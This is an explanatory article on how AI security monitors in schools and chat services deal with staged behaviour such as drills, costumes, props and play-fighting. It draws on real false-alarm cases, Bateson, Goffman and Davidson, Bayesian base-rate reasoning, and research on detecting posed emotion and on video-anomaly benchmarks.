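# How AI monitors should handle staged, costumed and performative human behavior

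## What AI monitors do and what counts as staged behavior

An AI monitor is a system that analyzes video, sound or text and raises an alert when it detects signs of possible danger. Schools run monitors on their security cameras to look for guns, and on students' documents and messages to look for threats. Chatbot companies run them on conversations. Much of what monitors detect is staged behavior, which imitates a dangerous act without being one, such as a lockdown drill, a Halloween costume, two children wrestling, or a murder in a short story.

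On the evening of October 20, 2025, a student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Maryland, waiting with friends for a ride home after football practice. A camera monitor flagged a possible gun, and police came. According to a lawsuit the students filed in November 2026, officers with guns drawn ordered four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. School safety staff had already canceled the alert by then (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

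### From the camera to the police car

The software at Kenwood came from Omnilert, a company in Virginia, and analyzes footage from cameras the school already owns. A model, the trained part of the software, searches that footage for shapes resembling firearms and gives each candidate a score that rises with the likelihood of a threat. The software alerts a human reviewer only when the score exceeds a threshold, the level above which the monitor or its operator takes a given action. The reviewer may get a video clip and an enlarged image of the suspected weapon. If the reviewer confirms the alert, Matthews explains, school officials decide whether to bring in the police.

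Other vendors work similarly. In *Human-Verified Threat Detection*, ZeroEyes lists four stages (analyze, detect, verify, alert) and says that only a very small fraction of frames reaches an analyst. At VOLT, whose software scans for a wider range of risks, the reviewer watches a few seconds before and after the flagged moment, and the company's chief executive told Education Week (2025) that the aim is a "quick, split-second decision." A reviewer can recognize an umbrella mistaken for a gun in a few seconds, but probably can't find out in that time that the drama club has booked the corridor.

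Omnilert's customers can also review alerts themselves. In Baltimore County, where Kenwood is, the school system's own safety staff look at the image. According to The Baltimore Banner, they can either cancel the alert, in which case nobody acts, or validate it and notify the police. That review worked quickly at Kenwood. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. and the reviewers had canceled it by 7:06. But the system also sends alerts and cancellations to other staff "for awareness." At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

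According to The Baltimore Banner, school officials said at the time that Omnilert was working as intended. That is defensible in a narrow sense, since the software sent a doubtful image to human reviewers, who rejected it. For the students on their knees, though, the monitor was the whole process from the camera to the handcuffs, and that process failed.

### Detectors, classifiers and models that answer in words

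Most camera monitors are object detectors. They learn from labeled pictures to draw a box around part of an image and attach a label and a score, such as "handgun, 0.87." An action detector takes in several seconds of video and scores movements such as a punch, a fall, or a crowd running. Neither has any information about why a person is holding an object or throwing a punch. This limitation led a Florida middle school to lock down in December 2025 over a student's clarinet.

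Text classifiers do the same for writing. They take a message, an essay or a chat and return a score for each of several categories, such as violence or self-harm. A threat and a line of dialogue can use exactly the same words, so much depends on who reads the flagged text next and what that person does. This became clear after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, when it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police.

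A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in words, and a plain language model works the same way with text alone. An operator can give a vision-language model a clip and the school calendar and ask what is going on, which is an advantage over a detector that only recognizes shapes. However, the model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong judgment, and a phrase like "this appears to be a rehearsal" includes no number on which the operator could set a threshold. Operators can also run a small detector on every camera and use a larger model to check only what the detector flags.

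### Who is in on it

Nobody at Kenwood was pretending, so the case is an ordinary false alarm, and the reviewers needed two minutes at most to see that there was no gun. Staged conduct is harder to judge because a reviewer who looks closely at a good replica will still see a gun. Only some people know that the object is a replica, and the main kinds of staged conduct differ mostly in who knows that the conduct is staged.

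| Kind | Who knows it is staged | Who may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | The organizers, and usually staff and participants | Passers-by, parents, anyone the organizers forgot or chose not to tell |
| Enactment or film shoot | Cast, crew and audience | Neighbors who see the actors but not the cameras |
| Costume and prop | The wearer, and people who know the occasion | Strangers who see the object without the occasion |
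| Play | The players, as long as all of them agree | A newcomer, and sometimes one of the players |
| Protest performance | The performers, and most onlookers after a moment | People who arrive late or see only a clip |
| Written fiction and jokes | The writer and the intended readers | Anyone who reads a fragment |
| Hoax | The hoaxer | Everyone else, by design |

Even within one row, drills can differ in how many of the people affected know about them. In June 2026 police ran an exercise at a school north of Atlanta that began with simulated shots, followed by a rapid police response and an incident command post. A television reporter took part, according to WSB-TV's *Active shooter drill held at North Fulton school* (2026), so the people inside knew it was a drill. That October, a shelter-in-place drill at a school in Stafford County, Virginia, set off an alert at every school in the county.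 People at the school holding the drill knew about it, but the alert reached the other schools with no indication that it came from a drill. The school division had to explain that there was no emergency, according to Potomac Local News' *Stafford schools say a shelter-in-place drill set off an alert* (2026).

Swatting, at the far end of the table, means phoning in a false emergency so that armed police rush to a place. False reports of school shootings are common enough that schools now have federal guidance on how to respond, which Blad's *'Swatting' Disrupts Schools* (2026) covers.

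### Bateson on play, Goffman on deception

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson's essay "A Theory of Play and Fantasy," in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), helps explain how people tell a mock fight from a real one. At a San Francisco zoo in January 1952, Bateson watched two young monkeys play. Their movements were similar to those of combat but not identical, and both he and the monkeys could tell it was not a fight. He concluded that animals can play only if they can exchange a signal meaning "this is play." He called this metacommunication, a message about how to take other messages. A playful nip stands for a bite but does not carry a bite's hostility.

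Bateson based this on his own observation and an argument, without an experiment, but several details still matter for monitors. He recognized the sequence as a whole as "not combat", and a detector that scores one frame at a time loses the information in that sequence. He also thought that most such signals stay implicit, so people usually read them correctly but cannot say what they noticed. If that is right, a developer who asks teachers to list the signs of a play fight will get an incomplete list, even though the teachers are good at spotting one.

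The signal can also fail. Bateson cites peace-making ceremonies in the Andaman Islands in which each side is free to strike the other. Sometimes people mistake the ritual blows for real ones, and the ceremony becomes a battle. People make the same mistake with fiction. When Big Sister, a character in a radio soap opera, caught a cold, some listeners mailed aspirin to the station. Bateson says other games, such as the hazing of new members, are built around the question "Is this play?" A monitor watching a hazing may be trying to determine whether it is play when the participants have not settled that themselves.

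The sociologist Erving Goffman took up Bateson's idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He defined a frame as the set of principles by which people organize their sense of what is going on. *Review Symposium* (Davis and Gamson, 1975) quotes his definitions of two ways to transform a frame. Keying turns an activity into something patterned on it that everyone involved knows is quite different, as when a robbery becomes a scene in a film. Fabrication is a deliberate effort by some people to give others a false belief about what is going on. Goffman counted practical jokes and psychology experiments as benign fabrications, and con games and frame-ups as exploitative ones.

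Most entries in the table above are keyings, and the hoax is a fabrication. An unannounced drill is harder to classify because it is a keying for the people who planned it and a fabrication for the people they did not tell. People can also misread a keying through honest error. Goffman's example is someone who sees a crew filming a bank robbery and thinks it is real. A camera monitor is always in that bystander's position because it was not part of the agreement to stage the scene.

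Goffman's distinction helps a monitor's operator work out where to get missing information. In a keying, somebody usually knows the truth and has no reason to hide it, such as the drama teacher, the drill coordinator or the child with the foam sword. The operator can ask that person or, better, arrange to be told beforehand. In a fabrication, the person who knows the truth wants to fool the audience, which may include the monitor. A fabrication can also make a real threat look staged, as when an attacker passes off a real weapon as a prop.

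### Three questions that come apart

People arguing about a flagged clip often mix up three questions. Is the recording authentic, meaning that a camera captured the event and nobody altered the footage? Is the event what it appears to be? Is anyone in danger?

Better detection of fake video would not help an AI monitor recognize that a stabbing in a school play is staged. Footage of the play is genuine, so every test for faked or AI-generated video will correctly pass it, even though nobody was stabbed or at risk.

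Suppose a student in a mask lunges at a friend with a rubber knife at the top of a staircase, and the friend falls and breaks a wrist. The video is genuine and the knife attack is staged, but the friend needs medical care. A monitor that outputs "prank, no action" correctly identifies the attack as staged but fails to get help for the injury.

The answer is less clear for a drill that nobody announced to the students. Bateson points out that a person can feel the full terror of a spear flung out of a 3D film although there is no spear in the theater. Students who believe there is a gunman will feel the same terror even though there is none, and they may jump from a window or call the police, who will arrive armed. Swatting depends on that armed response, which also happened at Kenwood without a hoaxer. The footage there was real, there was no gun, and the teenagers said the response was what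 put them in danger.

A fake image can also show a real emergency, as when a witness to an attack posts an AI-generated picture of it. A threat is different because nothing has happened yet. Bateson's example is the clenched fist, which refers to a punch that has not been thrown but may be in a moment. A monitor that reduces all three answers to one label, "real" or "staged," loses the answer to the third question, which the person deciding whether to send help needs.

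### False alarms, misses, base rates and calibration

The definitions of "false alarm" and "miss" depend on that third question. A false alarm is an alert about something that is not dangerous. A miss is a real danger that the monitor doesn't flag, or that the monitor or a reviewer dismisses as staged. By these definitions, an alert on the staircase prank is not a false alarm, because the prank is dangerous even if the knife is rubber. A human reviewer can also cause a miss by canceling a correct alert, so adding review reduces false alarms but may increase misses.

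The base rate is how often the real danger occurs among the situations the monitor examines, before anyone considers the evidence in a particular case. For guns in schools it is very low, and the number of situations is enormous. Baltimore County connected Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras, according to Matthews. Even at a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per camera per year, the county's reviewers would face about 19 false alarms a day. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. Judging such a system also requires knowing how many false alarms it raised and how many guns it missed. The number of missed guns is the hardest to get, because a gun that nobody notices leaves no record.

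A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events occur. If it gives 200 clips a 10 percent chance of being real, about 20 of them should prove real. Raw detector scores are not necessarily calibrated. A shape that scores 0.9 looks more like a gun to the detector than one that scores 0.6, but that doesn't mean nine in ten alerts with a score of 0.9 are guns. Someone has to check the scores against outcomes, and check again when conditions change. A detector that is well calibrated on ordinary school days can be far too confident on Halloween, when many people carry harmless objects shaped like weapons.

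## Why appearance alone cannot show whether an event is real

An engineer could fix a detector that is overconfident on Halloween if real attacks had some visible mark that performances lacked. "Communication and Convention," an essay by the philosopher Donald Davidson (published in Polish as *Komunikacja i konwencje*, 1997), gives a general reason to doubt that any mark people can produce at will could distinguish the two. The essay is about speech, but much of its argument also applies to camera footage.

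### An actor shouts "Fire!"

Davidson was arguing against Michael Dummett, another philosopher of language. Dummett held that, by general convention, listeners take anyone who utters a declarative sentence to be trying to say something true, except in special contexts. Davidson thinks nobody will dispute that a sentence can keep its meaning while a speaker uses it to assert something, tell a joke, complete a rhyme or relieve boredom. Meaning alone therefore doesn't settle whether the speaker is asserting anything. If a convention settles it, there should be some conventional sign of assertion beyond the sentence's meaning.

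Ordinary language has no such sign. The logician Gottlob Frege noticed this and added an assertion sign to his notation. Davidson thinks Frege should first have asked why the sign did not already exist, and answers with a story. An actor in a scene about a fire shouts "Fire!" as convincingly as he can and tells everyone to look at the smoke. Then the theater really catches fire, and he shouts the same words at the audience in vain. Frege's sign would not help him, because he would already have been using it while acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* quotes Davidson's prediction that "every joker, storyteller, and actor will immediately take advantage" of any such device.

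Davidson argues that the stage cannot be a conventional sign that assertions don't count. If there were such a convention, someone could turn it into a symbol, and no actor or director would use it. A sign meaning "I believe what I am saying" would also fail, because every liar would use it. A conventional sign has to be public, but a speaker can always hide an intention, so no convention can tie the sign to the intention.

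R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher, objected that a society could adopt a rule under which using a certain expression always counts as performing the act, even on stage. Mitchell Green answered that asserting something requires an intention, and a rule can't create an intention any more than it can create a belief. Green's answer seems right for monitors. A school could rule that anyone carrying a rifle-shaped object counts as an attacker, but the rule would not make a student in a soldier costume dangerous.

 

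Visible conduct can be copied. A director who wants a stage robbery to look real will include what people associate with robberies, such as the mask, the grip on the gun and the shouted orders. If a vendor announced that its monitor recognized attackers by how they hold a rifle, careful student filmmakers would soon teach their actors that grip for realism, without meaning to fool a monitor. An attacker can also make a real gun look like a toy by painting its tip orange, so a mark meaning "only pretend" is unreliable too.

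A Moscow audience faced a real version of Davidson's story on October 23, 2002, when armed Chechen militants seized a theater during the musical *Nord-Ost*. The show was about the Red Army in the Second World War, and the audience at first took the masked gunmen for part of it, according to CBS News' *Terror In Moscow*. Pomerantsev's *Remembering the Nord-Ost Siege* recounts that many people still thought so after the gunmen interrupted a love aria and fired into the air. One woman recalled that her fiancé understood before she did and told her family to lie down between the rows, according to The Moscow Times' *Dubrovka Theatre Siege Victims Remain Haunted 20 Years Later* (2022).

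CBS News reports that the audience realized the attack was real when the gunmen threatened to blow up the theater unless the Russian army left Chechnya. An actor could have said the same line, but it was probably informative because a demand about Chechnya did not fit a musical about the 1940s.

Davidson's argument about speech extends less well to some conduct. He wrote about signs that anyone can produce at will, and some visible evidence isn't like that. People often can't suppress a blush, for example. An actor can say "I'm bleeding" without preparation, but has to prepare stage blood and usually needs a gun to make a bullet hole. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green compares assertions to what biologists call handicaps, signals that are credible because faking them takes a lot of effort or resources. Physical damage fits that description better than most speech does.

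Davidson's conclusion is also about guarantees, which a monitor doesn't need. Evidence far short of proof can still greatly raise or lower the probability that an attack is real, and probability theory gives a way to calculate the change.

### Putting the argument into odds

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1 in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simple in this form:

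**odds of a real event after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears in real events divided by how often it appears in staged ones. A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that an event is real by 10, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Features that performers copy have a likelihood ratio near 1, because they appear about as often in staged events as in real ones. Suppose that 95 percent of real rifles have a long dark barrel and so do 90 percent of the replicas that students carry (both figures are invented). The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so seeing the barrel raises the probability that the rifle is real from 1 in 1,000 to only about 1.06 in 1,000. A sharper camera would help identify crude replicas, but it would help less with good ones, because most of the extra detail would look the same on a real rifle.

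Another example, also with invented numbers, is a camera in a school corridor that detects a rifle-shaped object. A real attacker accounts for 1 in 1,000 such detections on an ordinary day and 1 in 10,000 on a costume day. The rest are staged. People flee in 80 percent of the real cases and 1 percent of the staged ones, so fleeing has a likelihood ratio of 80.

| | Ordinary day | Costume day |
|---|---|---|
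| Odds of a real attacker before anyone flees | 1 to 999 | 1 to 9,999 |
| Odds after people flee | 80 to 999 | 80 to 9,999 |
| Probability of a real attack after people flee | about 7.4% | about 0.8% |

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100,000 detections on ordinary days, 100 are real attacks, and people flee in 80 of them. The other 99,900 are staged, and people flee in 999 of those. So 80 of the 1,079 scenes with people fleeing, or about 7.4 percent, are real.

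If the footage is identical on both days, a monitor that uses only the footage must give the same probability on both. The correct probabilities differ by a factor of about nine, so the monitor will be wrong on at least one day. An operator who knows the date can correct for the changed base rate. Whether 7.4 percent is enough to call the police depends on the alarm threshold.

The base rate could fall tenfold on the costume day because ten times as many harmless rifles pass the camera, while the number of attackers stays the same. A lower base rate therefore doesn't necessarily make the day safer.

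The absence of fleeing is also evidence. Nobody flees in 20 percent of real cases and 99 percent of staged ones, a ratio of about 0.2, so the probability that an event is real on an ordinary day falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000. In the first moments of the Moscow attack, a monitor following this rule would have lowered its estimate when it should have raised it.

Likelihood ratios are also easy to misuse. Multiplying the odds once for students running and again for their screams can count much of the same evidence twice. People who run from danger often scream as well, so the screams add much less than they would on their own. The ratio can also change with the occasion. If students on a costume day run from masked friends for fun, people might flee in 10 percent of staged cases instead of 1 percent. The ratio would then be 8, and the probability of a real attack would be less than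 0.1 percent.

### Do faces give acting away?

Performers may give themselves away through movements they can't control, however well they copy the rest. Psychologists have long studied this in facial expressions, especially smiles. One theory is that certain facial muscles respond to felt emotion and are very hard to move on purpose. The best-known candidate is the muscle around the eye, which raises the cheek in what researchers call a Duchenne smile. If the theory held for fear, a monitor could check whether the people in a clip were really afraid.

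Software has done well in the laboratory at telling genuine facial expressions from posed ones. *Detection of Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions of Emotion* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviews about two decades of work, including an early system that classified smiles with 93 percent accuracy from the timing and size of the movement as the smile began. But accuracy depends heavily on the data. One method scored 98.7 percent on one database and 76.1 percent on another. On a database with equal numbers of genuine and faked expressions of six emotions, where guessing would score 50 percent, two methods reached only 67 and 73 percent. A system trained on one database and tested on another scored 72 percent.

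People are poor at telling posed smiles from spontaneous ones by sight. Perusquía-Hernández, Ayabe-Kanamura and Suzuki (2019), in *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*, showed 73 volunteers 54 silent clips of smiles, each about five seconds long. The volunteers were right about 58 percent of the time. A classifier using muscle sensors on the face reached about 91 percent, but it had to learn each person's smiles separately, which a school camera can't do with a stranger. The eye muscle often said to distinguish spontaneous smiles was active in both kinds, and three of the people filmed said they found it hard to tell which of their own smiles were posed. The experimenters had removed the context from the clips, and many of the volunteers tried to fill it in by guessing what the smiling person was looking at.

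Pain and fear are closer to what a monitor would see in an emergency. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* describes an experiment in which software told real pain from faked pain with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 55 percent for trained observers. In a similar experiment, the figures were 88 and 49 percent. In *Pain E-motion Faces Database (PEMF)*, viewers found acted pain more convincing than real pain, judging posed expressions to be real 63 percent of the time and spontaneous ones 56 to 57 percent of the time. For fear, *Recognizing Genuine From Posed Facial Expressions* cites one study in which people could tell genuine expressions from posed ones and another in which neither adults nor children could.

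Faces do seem to give some evidence of whether an emotion is genuine. *Dynamic Displays Enhance the Ability to Discriminate Genuine and Posed Facial Expressions* (Namba, Kabir and colleagues, 2018) found that viewers rated genuine displays of amusement, disgust, sadness and surprise as more strongly felt than posed ones, and that moving images helped them tell the difference. But *Expression Authenticity* (Zloteanu and Krumhuber, 2021) found no strong support for the idea that certain muscles reliably reveal emotion, and concluded that people can produce genuine-looking displays.

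A face detector's likelihood ratio measures how much evidence it could add. If the detector were right 72 percent of the time about both real and acted fear, its ratio would be 72/28, or about 2.6, compared with 80 for people fleeing in the corridor example. A detector with 93 percent accuracy would have a ratio of about 13. On an ordinary day, a report of real fear from that detector would raise the probability of a real attack from 0.1 percent to about 1.3 percent, which is useful but far from decisive.

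Accuracy in a real corridor would probably be lower. Acted expressions tend to be more exaggerated than spontaneous ones, and *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses* (2026) treats as an open question whether systems trained on acted expressions work in everyday life. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) found no consistent method for deciding which expressions in training data are posed, although smiles are better understood than others. Corridor cameras also capture faces from a distance and at bad angles, and on a costume day masks hide many of them.

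Even a perfect detector of felt emotion could not show whether anyone is in danger, because an unannounced drill can terrify people and a real attacker may look calm.

### Evidence that is harder to copy

Better evidence usually comes from outside the performance. Five kinds remain largely useful even when the performer is skilled. They are listed below from most to least useful, based on a judgment of how hard each is to fake and how much it reveals about the particular event.

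Davidson's argument applies to what organizers tell an operator. Anyone can phone the school and say "it's only a rehearsal," so the statement is useful only if it is verified. An operator can call back on a number already on file or check a booking made before the event. An honest organizer can still be wrong. A coordinator who vouches for a drill may not know that somebody outside it has brought a real gun, so the statement should cover only particular people at a particular place and time.

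**Physical consequences.** Bullet holes, shattered glass and serious wounds are expensive or dangerous to fake, though some organizers imitate them, as the police did when they began their exercise north of Atlanta with simulated shots. More importantly, this evidence tends to appear after the harm. Before an attacker fires, the corridor is as undamaged as it would be if a student were carrying a prop. An injury doesn't prove an attack either, since a prank with a rubber knife can end in a broken wrist.

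How an event develops can help show whether it is real. Actors in a rehearsal stop, laugh and start the scene again, and a drill moves toward a planned end. Bateson, too, judged the monkeys' play from the whole sequence. The demand about Chechnya was evidence of this kind because it could not be explained as part of the musical. However, waiting for such evidence delays the response when speed matters most. A realistic drill may run without a break for longer than an operator can safely wait, and a real attacker can also pause or joke.

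Bystanders' reactions don't reliably show whether an event is real. People nearby may know things the camera cannot capture, such as whose costume it is, but when they don't, their reactions are no better evidence than the footage. In Pomerantsev's account of the Moscow theater siege, the audience screamed and rushed for the exits only after they understood that the attack was real. Bystanders can also run from a prank or because others are running, and participants in a drill may run because the exercise requires it.

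**Calendar and place** are the easiest of the five kinds of evidence to get, because an operator can know before an alert that it is Halloween or that the camera points at a stage. They are a good way to set the starting odds that an event is real. But they give no information about the particular person on camera, and an attacker can check the school calendar and choose a costume day. An operator who dismissed every alert on such days would miss every attack on them, including the 8 in every 100,000 detections in the corridor example where the attacker is real and people are already running.

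## Camera monitors facing costumes, props and play

A camera can't record the school calendar, the drama teacher's plans or what a child means by a gesture. A typical detector also discards much of what the camera records before anyone looks at it.

### From video to cropped picture

Developers shrink video to save computing power. *Deep Learning for Automatic Violence Detection* (Sernani, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2021) describes detectors that take in 16 frames at a time, about half a second of video, and reduce each frame from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 112 × 112, about 1/165 as many. An object 170 pixels wide, which a person would probably recognize, becomes about 10 pixels wide. A half-second clip of a punch is also too short to include an argument beforehand or laughter afterward, which could help show whether the punch was real.

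Gun detectors look for an object, so they can score single frames, but some developers also require the gun-like shape to persist across several frames. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (Olmos, Tabik and Herrera, 2017) describes an early system that raised an alarm only after five detections in a row, and did so correctly in 27 of 30 scenes. This rule filters out a shadow that resembles a pistol for one frame. It doesn't filter out props, because a student carrying a wooden rifle down a corridor appears in as many consecutive frames as an attacker would.

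A monitor can also use posture to judge whether someone is holding a gun. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) gives an example in which a detector mistook a student's book for a gun, but a version that took the student's posture into account did not. Posture can also help find a real gun that the person's hands partly cover.

After a detector finds a possible gun, the system often crops the image around it. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (Qi, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which a second model classifies this crop, which reduces false alarms. Cropping works well for telling a gun from an umbrella but poorly for telling a prop from a real gun, because it removes the stage, the other costumes and the teacher standing nearby.

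Human reviewers get some of this back from the video clip. In *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, Omnilert's chief executive told Musa that the company also gives them the camera's location. Fox News explains that once ZeroEyes' analysts confirm a gun, a linked notification system can alert every connected device in the building within seconds. A reviewer's mistake can therefore reach a whole school before anyone who knows the student has seen the picture.

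In ZeroEyes' *Senior Assassins* (2024), a post about a game in which high school students hunt each other with water guns, the company says its reviewers recognize toy guns nearly every day, so that schools and police can scale back their response. The superintendent may just get a text message saying that the gun was fake, according to WYSU's *Can AI make Northeast Ohio schools safer from gun violence?* (2024). These are the company's own claims, and neither source gives a count of how often its reviewers mistook a replica for a real gun or a real gun for a toy.

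The school district in Robinson, Texas, which uses VOLT, received alerts about other props: a stage sword, a toy gun at a basketball game, and a color guard rifle, which is a dummy that performers spin and toss in marching shows. *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) reports that the district identified them only after further investigation. VOLT's reviewers decide which alerts reach a school, so a person had presumably looked at each of these and passed it on. The district's staff were better placed to judge, since school staff usually know when the color guard practices and what props the school has.

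### The clarinet lockdown

On December 9, 2025, police received a ZeroEyes alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. It described a man in camouflage pointing a suspected weapon down a hallway and holding it "in the position of a shouldered rifle." The school went into lockdown, and police arrived within minutes.

An officer searched classrooms but found nobody who fit the description and heard no commotion, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025). Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. The officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy in a military costume with a clarinet.

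It was a Christmas-themed dress-up day. The boy told police he had come as a military character from the Christmas film *Red One*, and that he was "unaware" he had been holding the clarinet in a way that would set off an alert. He was also wearing a tactical vest, according to the police report obtained by WKMG News 6 (*Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*). Police took no further action.

ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo denied that the company's reviewers had got the alert wrong, telling The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school." He said that the boy had appeared to aim the clarinet at a door and had strongly resembled a shooter. He added that it was better to send police than not to, but whether that is true depends on the harm an armed response could do. The superintendent also said that the system had worked as intended.

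The principal, Melissa Laudani, wrote to families that a student had held a musical instrument "as if it were a weapon." She asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on a school campus." She did not mention the costume. One parent, Kylee Ciullo, told WKMG News 6 that the omission was unfair to the software, because people were joking about tubas without knowing that the boy was in military dress.

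The letter and the boy's account don't agree. If he was playing soldier, ZeroEyes flagged staged behavior. If he was only carrying his clarinet oddly, only his costume was staged, and the principal's warning was about something he hadn't done. The police report, as the two outlets describe it, doesn't make clear which account is right.

A better detector might have recognized the clarinet and prevented the lockdown. Adding the posture check that cleared a student holding a book would probably have made things worse, because this student was holding a long dark object at his shoulder, and the check would have counted that against him.

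The company's reviewers may have been able to recognize the instrument, since The Washington Post reports that dispatchers noticed it in the image that ZeroEyes had flagged. But WKMG News 6 mentions a further review of the school's security cameras, so the dispatchers may have seen footage that the reviewers had not. Time pressure could also explain why the two groups reached different conclusions. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Post that a reviewer will lean toward "weapon" when a computer reports a gun and seconds may matter.

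The school knew about the dress-up day, but neither outlet reports that anyone told the reviewers. A message that morning saying that some students had come as soldiers would have been much more useful than a calendar entry, and any teacher at the front door could have sent it. A calendar entry for "Christmas dress-up day" might not have helped much, because the name suggests elves and Santa hats, and a reviewer could reasonably have thought that a figure in camouflage and a tactical vest didn't fit.

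In the invented corridor example, knowing that it is a costume day lowers the probability of a real attacker from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. A rifle-like grip raises the estimate again, but probably by less than on other days, because children dressed as soldiers are more likely to pose like soldiers. The officer heard no shots, which was some evidence against an attack. The lack of voices meant little, because students are supposed to keep quiet in a lockdown.

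### Models that read the whole scene

A vision-language model could in principle combine information from the whole hallway, the other children's costumes and a note about the dress-up day. How well such models perform in tests depends heavily on the task.

AI camera monitors detect violence very well on a standard test. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026) used 799 clips from the XD-Violence collection. In one setup, separate models described the video, objects, sounds and speech, and a language model classified the clip as violent or not from their plain-text reports. This setup had an F1 score of 0.967. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of violent clips found, and a perfect score is 1. A single model given the raw clip scored 0.968. More elaborate setups, in which the models exchanged messages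 or searched a graph of the evidence, were less accurate.

XD-Violence, however, tests whether a model can recognize violence, with little regard to context. *CueBench* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the datasets in which the type of event alone determines whether a clip is abnormal. A high score on XD-Violence is therefore no evidence that a model can tell a rehearsal from an assault.

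CueBench was an attempt to test directly how well models use context. Its 2,950 YouTube videos cover 32 types of event, 14 of which can be normal or abnormal depending on the circumstances. For example, climbing a cliff is normal with safety gear but abnormal without protection. The best model, which Yu and colleagues had trained for the task, scored 57 percent at naming the event and 32 percent at recognizing the anomaly, although part of that drop probably comes from the larger number of possible answers. A small general-purpose model described footage that included vandalism as "a peaceful protest or demonstration."

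Most of the general-purpose models in CueBench are now old, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, and current ones would probably score higher. The test also mostly covers rules and safety precautions, so a model could learn all of it and still mistake a stage fight for a real one.

*Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video* (Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert, 2026) comes closer to the problem of staged conduct. It tested recent vision-language models on pairs of nearly identical synthetic videos, one showing violence and the other a harmless activity. The models did only slightly better than chance. Giving the figures stable colors helped the models track who was attacking whom, but it didn't remove the underlying weakness. Models may do better with real people than with synthetic ones.

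One likely reason models score 0.97 on one test and close to guessing on another is that ordinary violent clips differ from harmless ones in many ways, such as broken glass, screaming or a crowd backing away, while the paired videos remove nearly all of those clues. If so, a model with an excellent score may be relying largely on such surrounding details, which film crews deliberately reproduce.

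Vision-language models can also fail to flag real danger. *Federated Learning for Video Violence Detection* (2025) found that models without special training tended to label a video "normal" when they were uncertain. The label doesn't show that uncertainty, so nobody will review the video even if the danger is real. Accuracy also varies with the footage. *Frugal Federated Learning for Violence Detection* (2025) found that untuned models did well on one collection of fight videos and worse on another, so a vendor's accuracy figure may not hold in a particular school.

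Operators can improve a monitor's judgments by changing what they ask it. *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) had a model judge the environment, the objects and the changes over time separately, which worked better on two standard tests than a single judgment of the whole video. *AnyAnomaly* (2025) lets users define what is abnormal, because a car that is normal on a road may not be on a campus. A school could describe a dress-up day to such a system, but it would have to word the exception narrowly, since "students in military costume are normal today" would also cover an attacker in camouflage.

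### Hugs, high fives and mock fights

Violence detectors have trouble telling affection from violence. A hug, a high five and a punch all bring two bodies together quickly, and they can look alike in a half-second clip of tiny images.

Researchers in Italy built the AIRTLab dataset to measure this. *A dataset for automatic violence detection in videos* (Bianculli, Falcionelli and colleagues, 2020) describes its 350 clips of amateur actors, which average under six seconds. In 120 clips the actors hug, greet each other, gesture, jump or exchange high fives, and in the other 230 they punch, kick, choke, stab and shoot. Two cameras filmed every scene in the same room, so the clips show only 175 performances.

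Sernani and colleagues tested three detectors on these clips, and on average all three had a higher error rate on the harmless clips than on the violent ones. The detector with the smallest gap between the two rates flagged about 6 percent of the harmless half-second pieces and missed about 3 percent of the violent ones. In one test run, another detector flagged 28 of 232 harmless pieces and missed 6 of 476 violent ones.

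Even with an error rate of 6 percent, that detector would raise about 3.5 false alarms an hour if a corridor camera recorded just one half second of this kind of contact per minute. The real figure could well be higher, because the researchers divided the pieces between training and testing at random. Pieces of the same hug could end up in both, which makes the test easier.

One of the three detectors flagged nearly a third of the harmless clips in a small collection of crowd videos, probably because it had too little data to learn from. All three told fights from ordinary play with about 97 to 98 percent accuracy on 1,000 clips of ice hockey. Hockey players collide constantly, so a detector evidently can learn to distinguish rough contact from a fight, at least within one sport. This is weak evidence of how well detectors would handle a wrestling practice or a dance rehearsal, where the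 normal movements are different.

Play-fighting is harder still, and AIRTLab doesn't test it. Bianculli and colleagues list no mock fights among the harmless actions, while the violent clips are all mock fights, with a plastic toy gun, a plastic toy knife and a wooden cane wrapped in bubble wrap. A detector with a perfect score on AIRTLab has learned to classify a pretend stabbing as violent, so it will raise an alert when two friends play-fight in a corridor.

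Bateson recognized the monkeys' game from the whole sequence, and a human reviewer with a longer clip can do the same. The reviewer might see the friends swap roles, pause to laugh, or hold back a punch. A reviewer who gets only the flagged half second has little more information than the detector had.

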